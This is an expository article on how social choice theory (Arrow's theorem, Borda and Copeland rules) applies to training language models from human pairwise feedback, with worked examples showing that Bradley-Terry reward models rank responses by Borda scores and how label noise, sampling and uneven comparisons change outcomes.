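# Where the assumptions of social choice theory fail in AI training, and which results survive

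## What classical theory assumes and what training on human feedback does

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. It grew out of an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet about elections. It took its modern form in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow listed a few reasonable-looking conditions on a voting procedure and proved that no procedure meets them all.

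Researchers have recently begun to apply social choice theory to the training of AI language models. Companies train these models partly on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The people often disagree, and the training has to settle the disagreement. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argued that this is an aggregation problem of the kind social choice theorists have studied for decades, and that AI developers should draw on that research. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) surveyed the work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

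The theorems of social choice rest on assumptions about elections, and most of those assumptions fail in AI training. When a theorem's assumptions fail, its conclusion may still hold in some altered form or may be false, so we have to check each theorem separately.

### The classical model

The textbook model starts from a finite set of alternatives (the options to choose among) and a known, finite list of voters. Each voter ranks all the alternatives. The ranking is complete, meaning the voter can compare any two alternatives, and transitive, meaning a voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A profile is the collection of all voters' rankings, and a voting rule is a function that returns a decision for every possible profile. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes social choice functions, which return a winner, from social welfare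 functions, which return a ranking of all alternatives.

In this set-up, the alternatives and the voters are fixed before anyone asks about preferences, and the rule must work for any preferences the voters turn out to have. Three alternatives allow 13 rankings if ties count, so three voters can produce 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). In Arrow's version, the rankings record only order, not how strongly anyone feels. Arrow defended this by arguing that it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

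A small election from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* is enough to define most of the vocabulary. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

A has the most first places, eight, but 13 of the 21 voters put A last. When the candidates are compared two at a time, C beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. An alternative that beats every other by majority, as C does here, is a **Condorcet winner**.

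The **Copeland rule** ranks alternatives by the number of these pairwise contests they win. C wins three, B two, D one and A none, so the Copeland ranking is C, B, D, A.

The **Borda rule** also uses the size of each victory. With four candidates, each voter gives three points to their first choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last. B wins with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20. Adding up head-to-head votes gives the same totals. For example, 13 voters prefer B to A, 10 prefer B to C and all 21 prefer B to D, which makes 44. Dividing by 63 (21 voters times three opponents) gives B an average win rate of about 70%, against 60% for C. In this form, the **Borda score** is the chance that a randomly drawn voter prefers the alternative to a randomly drawn competitor. This is the form that matters for AI, because it is defined even when nobody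 gives a complete ranking.

A Condorcet winner need not exist. If three voters have the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This loop of majorities is a **Condorcet cycle**, and it appears even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

The choice of voting rule matters most when majority preferences form a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of such a cycle with 23 voters and three alternatives. The Borda rule returns the ranking C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, returns A, B, C. Ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by discarding its narrowest majority, returns B, C, A. The Copeland rule ties all three alternatives, since each wins exactly one pairwise contest.

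People still dispute whether B or C should have won the 21-voter election. Condorcet's supporters argue that C would defeat any other candidate in a head-to-head vote, so no majority has a reason to overturn the result. Perhaps the best reply comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, who uses one of Condorcet's own examples.

In that example 81 voters rank three alternatives. A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C easily, yet B has the higher Borda score, 109 to 101. Saari sets aside 30 voters whose rankings form a cycle, ten for each ranking, and three more who form the reverse cycle, because their opinions are symmetrical and arguably cancel out. Among the remaining 48 voters, B beats A by 28 to 20, so anyone who accepts that the other voters' opinions cancel out has a reason to prefer Borda's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists serious defenders on both sides.

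### Conditions on a rule, and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theorists usually compare rules by the general conditions, or axioms, that they satisfy. Three axioms recur throughout the work on AI, and the 21-voter election illustrates each.

A rule satisfies **unanimity** (also called Pareto optimality) if it ranks y above z whenever every voter prefers y to z. All 21 voters prefer B to D, so a unanimous rule must rank B above D, as Borda and Copeland both do.

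A rule satisfies **pairwise majority consistency** if, whenever the majority verdicts on each pair form a ranking, it returns that ranking. Here they form the ranking C, B, D, A. Copeland returns this ranking, but Borda returns B, C, A, D and so fails the condition.

**Arrow's independence** (the independence of irrelevant alternatives) holds if the collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. Borda also fails this condition. Suppose the seven voters with the ranking B, D, C, A change it to B, C, D, A. None of the 21 voters has changed how they rank B against C, but C gains seven points and overtakes B with 45.

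Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take in a profile and return a collective preference. If there are more than two alternatives, no such rule meets all five of these conditions:

1. It accepts every possible profile of rankings.
2. It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. It satisfies unanimity.
4. It satisfies independence.
5. It has no dictator, meaning no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

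Each familiar voting rule violates at least one of the conditions. Deciding every pair by majority violates only the second, because it can produce Condorcet cycles, and the Borda count violates only independence. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is that a rule for combining rankings has to give up some independence if it is to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes.

### How feedback training works

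A language model is a **policy**, π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers. The result is the **reference policy**, π_ref, the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The developer collects prompts and two or more responses to each, typically by sampling from the model. A **rater** compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a label. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and split it into pairs, so a ranking of four yields six labels. Many also replace the labels on each pair with the majority choice before training, as Halpern and colleagues report.

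The labels reflect the **win rate**, which is the share of the rater population that prefers y to z on prompt x. Nobody observes this share directly.

$$P_x(y \succ z) = \Pr_i[\,y \succ_i z\,]$$

The next step turns labels into scores. A **reward model** is a function r(x, y) that gives every prompt and response a single number. In practice it is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, and developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which links score differences to win rates through a logistic curve:

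$$P_x(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores correspond to a win rate of 50%, and a lead of one point to about 73%. Write y⁺ for the response that the rater chose and y⁻ for the one that lost. **Bradley-Terry training** then looks for the parameters that minimise this loss over all the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

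A label that agrees with a two-point lead adds 0.13 to the loss, and a label that contradicts it adds 2.13. So if 70 of 100 raters prefer y to z, and these are the only data, the loss is smallest when y leads by about 0.85 points, where the logistic curve gives a 70% probability that a rater prefers y.

The 70–30 split could mean that all 100 raters share one opinion and report it with some noise, or that 70 firmly want y and 30 just as firmly want z. The loss is identical in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe the noise interpretation as the usual one, with raters treated as interchangeable sources of evidence about a common truth. It has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Where they disagree, fitting the reward model also decides between their preferences, and under ideal conditions it ranks responses by their Borda scores.

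Finally the developer adjusts the policy so that it produces responses with high scores, while charging it for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are the same. The **KL penalty** has a weight, τ, which sets the price of departing from the reference. If the optimisation succeeds completely, and nothing restricts which policies it can reach, the solution is

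$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big).$$

If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores a point higher, training with τ = 1 makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With τ = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. A small mistake in the scores can therefore cause a very large difference in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

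Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy shows that the score equals τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when developers subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so they can put the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry loss and train on the labels directly.

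A language model can also supply the labels. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a separate language model compares the responses. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, this feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two responses marked A and B, and its probability of answering A or B becomes a training example for the reward model. The reward model's loss function stays the same. Instead of disagreeing about individual responses, people disagree about what the principles should be and what to do when principles conflict.

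Anthropic, at least, still uses human pairwise labels as one source of feedback among several, but it is hard to tell from the leading companies' 2026 documents how much they rely on these labels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, beside safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says the later stages of training aim at the values in Claude's constitution, and mentions synthetic data generated by other models. Its passages on training data and crowd workers give no figure for the share of human comparisons. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra attributes part of the model's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could equally mean grading by human raters, by AI judges or with rubrics (written checklists for scoring a response).

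### The two settings side by side

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared elections and feedback training on four points:

| | Classical social choice | Feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list, such as the candidates in an election | An infinite but structured space of prompts and responses, of which raters see samples |
| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, who often rank every alternative | Pairwise comparisons from raters who may not represent the population, with no guarantee about who judges what |
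| Goal | One winner, or the top few | A function that scores any alternative, including ones nobody has seen |
| Evaluation | Axioms, or distortion (the utility lost through the rule's choice) | Accuracy of the reward model, or the results of a policy that uses it, across all possible prompts and responses |

In election terms, feedback training aims to produce a way to rate the current candidates and anyone who might ever stand. Axioms written for elections need rewording before they can apply to this goal. Dai and Fleisig ask that the reworded axioms concern scores instead of a single winner, and that they distinguish what holds for the alternatives and voters in the training data from what holds for all alternatives and voters. Some axioms do not carry over. The majority criterion, which says that an alternative most voters rank first must win, has no clear counterpart when the aim is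 no longer to pick a winner.

The left-hand column describes the textbook model, but social choice theory is broader. Conitzer and colleagues point to work on voters who rank only a few alternatives and to a large literature on rules that return probability distributions. Existing theory may therefore already cover some of the differences between the columns.

An analysis must also specify what counts as an alternative. Dai and Fleisig use prompt-response pairs, because the reward model has to score every pair, and they assume that all pairs are comparable. The labels give little support to that assumption. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every score on one prompt would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. For most purposes it is safer to fix a prompt and treat the responses to it as the alternatives, as Halpern and colleagues do in much of their analysis.

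Their survey identifies two features of AI training that a purely classical treatment misses. One is that the reward model must generalise from the responses raters judged to other responses, from the chosen prompts to the prompts users will write, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. A classical rule does none of this, because every voter has filled in a ballot that lists every alternative.

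The other is that people deal with the policy and never see the reward model, so good properties of the scores need not carry over to what people receive. Suppose every rater prefers y to z and the reward model scores y one point higher, which satisfies unanimity. Suppose also that the reference policy produces y 1% of the time and z 99% of the time. With τ = 1, the ideal policy after training multiplies the odds of y against z by 2.7, but it still produces z about 97% of the time. A user who asks the question once will almost certainly get the answer that every rater thought worse. Whether unanimity has failed depends on whether one applies it to the scores, to the change from the reference policy, or to the responses that people receive.

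## Pairwise labels instead of complete rankings

Bradley-Terry training builds a ranking of responses from scattered pairwise labels, and the voting rule it applies depends on how the developer collected those labels.

A small population is enough to show this. A hundred raters have opinions about three responses to the same prompt:

| Raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C |
| 45 | B, C, A |

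A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A is the Condorcet winner, and a majority also ranks it first. But 45 raters put A last, nobody puts B lower than second, and all 100 prefer B to C.

We assume for now that the reward model can give each response any score. Real reward models compute every score from shared parameters, which limits the combinations of scores they can give and causes further failures.

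### Known win rates give the Borda rule

Suppose the developer knows the exact win rate for every pair among the n responses to a prompt, and gives every pair equal weight. Bradley-Terry training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\sum_{y\neq z}P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Now raise the score of one response, y, by a small amount. Each rival z contributes to the change in the loss, and its contribution is the gap between the win rate the model predicts and the actual win rate:

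$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=\sum_{z\neq y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, which means

$$\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z)=\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The left side is n − 1 times the Borda score of y. So the fitted model matches every response's average win rate exactly, even if it gets the individual win rates wrong.

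It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. The rate at which y would beat an exact copy of itself is σ(0) = ½. Adding this to both sides makes the right side f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses z, including y. The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

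In the example, B's Borda score is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, A's is 0.55 and C's is 0.225. If A's score is fixed at zero, the best fit gives B about 0.53 and C about −0.99. B comes out on top, although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted win rates show how this happens:

| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

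The model's predicted win rate for A is too low against B and too high against C by the same amount, so A's average stays at 55%. A single score per response cannot reproduce all three win rates, so minimizing the loss matches only the averages. Policy training then magnifies B's lead in score. If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often and the KL weight is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 99.5% of the time.

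Halpern and colleagues trace the identity between actual and fitted averages to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on rating chess players from tournament results. When every pair of players meets equally often, his ratings rank the players by total wins. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the identity in 1952, as did Lester Ford a few years later. All of them assumed that the win rates came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and others (2009) came closest to the general form above, which doesn't need that assumption. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF.

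Whether B is a bad answer is debatable. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptance over the support of a narrow majority, and B is acceptable to everyone here. Critics usually object that such a rule rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A response's Borda score also depends on which competing responses the developer samples, since it is an average over them.

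### Majority verdicts give the Copeland rule

Many developers keep only the majority choice on each pair, which changes the voting rule even though it looks like data cleaning.

Every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so the sum on the left of the equation above becomes the number of majority contests that y wins. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and training now ranks responses by their majority wins, which is the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. From this they show that when every voter has a complete ranking, the modified training satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, and it puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. In the example, A has two wins, B one and C none, so A moves to the top.

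The drawback is that the size of each majority no longer matters, so A's lead of 55 to 45 over B counts as much as B's lead of 100 to 0 over C. If six of the 55 raters who prefer A to B adopt the other group's ranking, B and C both beat A by 51 to 49, and A drops from first place to last. The Borda order remains B, A, C.

The theorem also has a technical problem. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that the loss has a finite minimum only under a condition on the wins. If comparisons link two responses, directly or through others, a chain of wins must lead from each to the other. The original win rates meet this condition, because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B. The majority verdicts here do not meet it, because A never loses, so training can always reduce the loss further by raising A's score. The same is true whenever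 the majority verdicts form a ranking, which is the case that pairwise majority consistency is about.

Siththaranjan and colleagues penalise large scores by adding the term (λ/2)Σr(y)² to their loss, which ensures that a minimum always exists. This adds λr(y) to the right side of the equation. That side still increases with the score, so the scores still give the ranking by majority wins.

The distances between the scores, however, depend on a technical setting, λ. With the loss summed over the three pairs, A leads B by about 1.8 points when λ = 0.1 and by about 3.4 when λ = 0.01. The policy will therefore favour A much more strongly in the second case, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both.

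### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues begin by asking why feedback training works so well in practice if it amounts to the Borda rule and Borda violates the majority conditions that social choice theorists care about.

A second label on every comparison would roughly double the cost of labelling, so developers usually buy one. Xiao and colleagues therefore assume that every pair of responses carries exactly one label. Each observed win rate is then 1 or 0 without any majority vote, and the Borda and Copeland rankings of the collected labels coincide. If the labels form a ranking, training returns it, and if one response wins all its comparisons, training puts it first. The caveat about finite minima applies here too. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental" because it is a by-product of developers saving money on labels.

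The theorem is correct, but the majority it respects is a majority of one person per pair. It gives no assurance about the population. Suppose the developer draws a separate random rater for each of the three pairs. All raters prefer B to C, so that label is certain, and the other two can fall in four ways:

| Winner of A–B | Winner of A–C | Probability | Order after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.3025 | A, B, C |
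| B | A | 0.2475 | B, A, C |
| B | C | 0.2025 | B, C, A |
| A | C | 0.2475 | three-way tie |

Training reflects the labels accurately in every row. But A, the true Condorcet winner, is the observed winner only 30% of the time, compared with 45% for B. In the other 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle, and B and C receive equal scores even though every rater prefers B to C.

The pairwise labels still follow the Borda rule on average. Across many draws, A wins an average of 1.10 comparisons and B wins 1.45, twice their Borda scores. If similar sets of responses appear for thousands of prompts, and the reward model learns to score them alike, the pooled labels approach the population's win rates and B ranks above A. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the reward model generalises well, as developers want it to.

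Adding a few more labels helps little. With three random raters per pair and a majority vote, A is the observed winner about 33% of the time. A pair needs roughly 270 raters for a true 55% majority to appear as the observed majority 95% of the time.

The outcome also depends on who labels which pairs. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its training data, in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. When one person judges all three pairs in the example, the labels never form a cycle, and A wins 55% of the time. Training on that prompt then follows the ranking of whoever happened to label it. Social choice theorists call this procedure a random dictatorship.

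Xiao and colleagues prove that training on one label per pair violates unanimity, but they count a pair as unanimous when all its labels agree, so a pair with only one label is always unanimous. Under that definition, any method that assigns scores violates unanimity when three labels form a cycle. The tie between B and C is the more worrying failure because the whole population agrees about that pair.

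The assumption that every pair has a label is also demanding, since nine responses make 36 pairs. Suppose that X beats Y but loses to five other responses, that Y beats another five, and that nobody compares the remaining pairs. These labels are consistent with a ranking that puts X above Y. But X has one win and five losses, and Y has five wins and one loss, so a strong enough penalty on large scores will put Y above X. This could not happen if every pair had a label, because the higher response in a ranking would always have more wins. Some public data sets avoid the problem by comparing only two responses to each prompt. No cycle can arise there, and the theorem guarantees only that the preferred response gets the higher score.

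### Uneven numbers of comparisons

In practice some pairs attract more labels than others. Write n(y, z) for the number of labels on a pair. With enough labels to reveal the true win rates, the condition for the minimum becomes

$$\sum_{z\neq y}n(y,z)\,P(y\succ z)=\sum_{z\neq y}n(y,z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

Each response now has its own mix of opponents, so no single increasing function f applies to all of them, and the proof that training follows Borda no longer holds.

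In the 55–45 population, B ranks first as long as the developer compares all pairs equally often. If the developer collects more than 4.5 times as many labels on A–B as on each of the other pairs, A ranks first instead, even though no rater has changed their mind. A developer might reasonably do this to get more evidence on a close call.

Uneven numbers of comparisons per pair can also keep the majority's choice from ranking first. Noothigattu and colleagues give a data set in which a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but Bradley-Terry training puts b first, about 0.32 points above a, with c far behind. If b had beaten c by only 4 to 1, a and b would have tied. The additional wins over c raise b's score enough to outweigh its narrow loss to a.

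If every pair had been compared equally often, b would still have ranked above a. The average win rate is 60% for a and about 65% for b, so the Borda rule also prefers b. To see how common such conflicts are, Noothigattu and colleagues sampled win rates uniformly for three alternatives whose pairwise majorities form a ranking. Bradley-Terry training contradicted that ranking in 16.6% of cases. The frequency in real preference data may differ, since these win rates were drawn at random.

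Merging data sets can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two data sets. One set also contains 101 comparisons of c with b, of which c wins 100, and the other contains 101 comparisons of b with a, of which b wins 100. Training on either set alone puts a above c. Training on both together puts c above a, because c nearly always beats b and b nearly always beats a. They reasonably regard this behaviour as sensible, but it means that two teams whose data sets produce the same ranking of a and c can get the opposite ranking when they pool their data.

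Missing comparisons can overturn a unanimous preference. Suppose half the raters rank four responses Y, Z, W, X and the other half rank them W, X, Y, Z. Everyone prefers Y to Z, but the developer collects labels only on Y–X, Z–W and W–X. Raters split evenly on Y–X and Z–W, so Y gets the same score as X, and Z gets the same score as W. Everyone prefers W to X. If 5% of labels are slips, W leads X by about 2.9 points, so Z leads Y by the same amount.

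Noothigattu and colleagues prove that two properties hold even with uneven counts, for a wide class of models that includes Bradley-Terry. The first is monotonicity, which means that an extra label for a over b never lowers a's score or raises b's relative to any other response. This is harder to prove than it sounds because a new label shifts every score at once. The second is a limited form of unanimity. If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every third response, then a scores at least as high as b. The four-response example does not meet this condition because nobody compared Y with W.

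### Raters who contradict themselves

All of these results assume that each label reflects a settled preference. Researchers have recently tested this assumption by asking people the same question twice.

The most direct evidence comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and people could answer "about the same", so some changes may be ties rather than reversals.

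If people had only two options and answered independently each time, 68% agreement would mean that a single label matches the rater's usual choice about 80% of the time. Random errors at this rate would do limited damage to the rankings. In the 55–45 population, reversing a fifth of all labels changes the Borda scores to 0.635 for B, 0.53 for A and 0.335 for C, but the order stays the same. A's majorities shrink from 55% to 53%, so detecting them reliably would take around 750 labels per pair, up from 270.

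But the slips were more frequent when preferences were slight, and that can change the outcome. Suppose 55 raters slightly prefer A to B, and 45 strongly prefer B. At the rates in this study, labels would match raters' usual choices about 71% of the time in the first group and 85% in the second. A would win only about 46% of the labels, so the recorded majority would favour B. It is debatable whether this counts as an error, because inconsistent answers make the labels reflect strength of preference, which Arrow deliberately left out of his model.

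In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing data sets that contain ratings from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases where one person had rated identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of these cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

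In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the corresponding figure was 35.7%. This probably overstates the problem, because four of the seven prompt pairs behind it differ in meaning, so a careful rater should score them differently. On the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points. Ratings can also drift without affecting comparisons, since someone who scores everything ten points higher one day will still prefer the same responses.

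The most consequential finding is that raters' inconsistency is related to their opinions. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This may be partly because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if errors are correlated with opinions, whatever the reason, collecting more labels will not average them out.

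In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain each choice. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and many went on to justify a response they had rejected. This suggests that many choices are weakly held, but it does not establish that people would choose differently on a second look, since the explanation page showed one response with nothing to compare it to.

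Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 16% of the labels at random halved a small model's average score gap between chosen and rejected responses, while halving a larger model's gap took 33%. The small model's accuracy at predicting choices stayed above 61% even with 30% of labels reversed. The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If 20% of labels flip at random, a 90% win rate appears as 74%, and the score gap falls from 2.2 points to about 1. The better response still has the higher score, so a developer who checks only accuracy will see little sign of the smaller gap.

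Reversing the 30% of labels on which the model was least certain nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This was a harsh test, since people who hesitate would reverse only perhaps half of the close calls. Even so, it points to the same conclusion as the repeat judgments, that people are least reliable on the pairs where errors do the most harm.

### Why disagreement and noise look alike

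As the 70–30 split showed, the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for divided raters as for unreliable ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by letting each judgment depend on a hidden context h, meaning anything that affects the rater but that the reward model never sees. Leaving ties aside, the win rate is

$$P(y\succ z)=\Pr_h\big[u(y,h)>u(z,h)\big],$$

where u is the rater's utility. The context could be the rater's identity, in which case the win rate reflects disagreement. It could equally be the rater's mood or a lapse of attention. The reward model receives only the win rate, after the average over h.

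A population of 100 identical people, each of whom ranks A, B, C 55% of the time and B, C, A the rest of the time, has the same win rates as the 55–45 population. Every result in this section that depends only on win rates is therefore the same for both.

Some kinds of noise produce a detectable pattern in the labels. If the labels came from one shared set of utilities plus Bradley-Terry noise, the odds of A beating C would equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. In the example, the odds of A beating B are 55 to 45 and B always beats C, so A should always beat C, but it does not. A developer with many labels per pair could therefore rule out Bradley-Terry noise, but not noise in general. This check is impossible with only one label per pair.

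If the labels are noisy reports of a shared opinion, collecting more of them will bring the average closer to that opinion. If people disagree, more labels only measure the disagreement more precisely, and the voting rule still decides whose preference prevails. Halpern and colleagues point out that when each person makes only one comparison, an even split doesn't show whether the population is indifferent or divided between strong, opposite preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues add the possibility that some raters have no preference and answer because the task requires it.

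Asking the same people the same question more than once can tell these cases apart. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with judgments of similarity rather than preference, having people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When the same pair came up again later, with the responses in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the original. Different people agreed much less with each other. Their agreement on similarity of meaning was 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement within one point is a loose standard, but the pattern suggests that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between raters. A developer could run the same test on preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference data sets the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

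## An open-ended space of responses

The examples so far gave each prompt a short list of responses, like the candidates on a ballot. In practice, a prompt has countless possible responses, so somebody has to choose which ones raters will compare, and that choice can determine the result.

### What counts as an alternative

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) mention in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the alternatives could also be the language models that wrote the responses, instead of the responses themselves or prompt-response pairs. The choice affects how much evidence there is about each alternative. A newly generated response usually appears in a single comparison, while a model that wrote thousands of responses appears in thousands. But a reward model has to rank different answers from the same model, and a ranking of models provides no way to do that.

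Developers ultimately choose a whole policy, meaning a setting of the model's parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats these settings as the alternatives and makes the problem manageable by describing each model by its effects on people.

In their set-up, a query consists of a situation and two options, and the model picks one option at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. Each option has a list of numerical features. A person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights, v_i, differ from person to person. For a query q, let α_q be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and let p_q be the probability that the model picks the first. The model's impact is an average over the queries it will face:

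$$\psi=\mathbb{E}_q\big[(p_q-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_q\big]$$

Person i gains v_i · ψ on average, compared with tossing a coin on every query. Two models with the same impact ψ are therefore equally good for everyone, even if their parameters differ.

Suppose that on half of all queries the first option is one unit more concise, and on the other half it is one unit more cautious. A model that picks the concise option 90% of the time and the cautious option 50% of the time has impact (0.2, 0). Someone who values a unit of conciseness at 3 and a unit of caution at 1 gains 0.6 per query over a coin toss.

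Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts, together with those that models can only approach, form a convex set, so any average of two impacts in the set is also in it. In the example, the set is a square. They also prove that each impact inside the set corresponds to a single parameter setting, ignoring changes that affect no query. Choosing a model is then equivalent to choosing a point in a convex set over which everyone has linear preferences, a problem on which economists already have many results.

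One such result concerns rules that settle each query by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts an option. These rules are strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. They are also unanimous, but only in the sense that if everyone has identical preferences, the rule picks the model best for them. This is much weaker than requiring the rule to respect every pairwise preference that everyone shares.

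The framework also describes RLHF in a new way. If the training queries have the same distribution as the queries in use, ordinary training on anonymous labels produces a model with the same impact as a lottery that draws a random rater for each query and follows that rater's choice. The matching of averages behind the Borda result explains this. In the 55–45 population, the fitted model gets the individual win rates wrong, but across the three pairs it picks each response as often as random raters would. Each rater therefore does as well under the model as under the lottery, whatever their utilities for the three responses.

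A developer can also guarantee that nobody does worse than some minimum, because such a guarantee is a linear constraint on the impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues used preferences that 2,387 people had expressed about language model responses to calculate that ordinary RLHF would leave some of them worse off than coin tosses would. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare.

All of this depends on utilities being linear in a fixed set of features and on the developer knowing which queries the model will receive. The model also only chooses between two options it is given. The framework therefore handles the enormous number of possible models, but it assumes a finite set of possible answers.

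### The result depends on the sample

The Borda score averages over sampled competitors, so it depends on how often each one appears. Let D(z) be the share of sampled responses that are z, and count a response that meets its own copy as winning half the time. Halpern and colleagues define the score with these shares:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\sum_z D(z)\,P(y\succ z)$$

If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from D, the proof that training follows Borda still works, with D(z) as the weight on each competitor z.

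In the 55–45 population, 55 raters rank the responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. Let a, b and c be the shares of the three responses in the sample. Then

$$\text{Borda}(A)=0.5a+0.55b+0.55c,\qquad \text{Borda}(B)=0.45a+0.5b+c.$$

Subtracting the first from the second, and using a + b = 1 − c, gives

$$\text{Borda}(B)-\text{Borda}(A)=0.45c-0.05(1-c)=0.5c-0.05.$$

The difference is zero when c is 0.1, so A has the top score if C makes up less than 10% of the sample, and B does if C makes up more. The winner changes even though no rater has changed their mind. More labels would not help, because the formula already uses the exact win rates.

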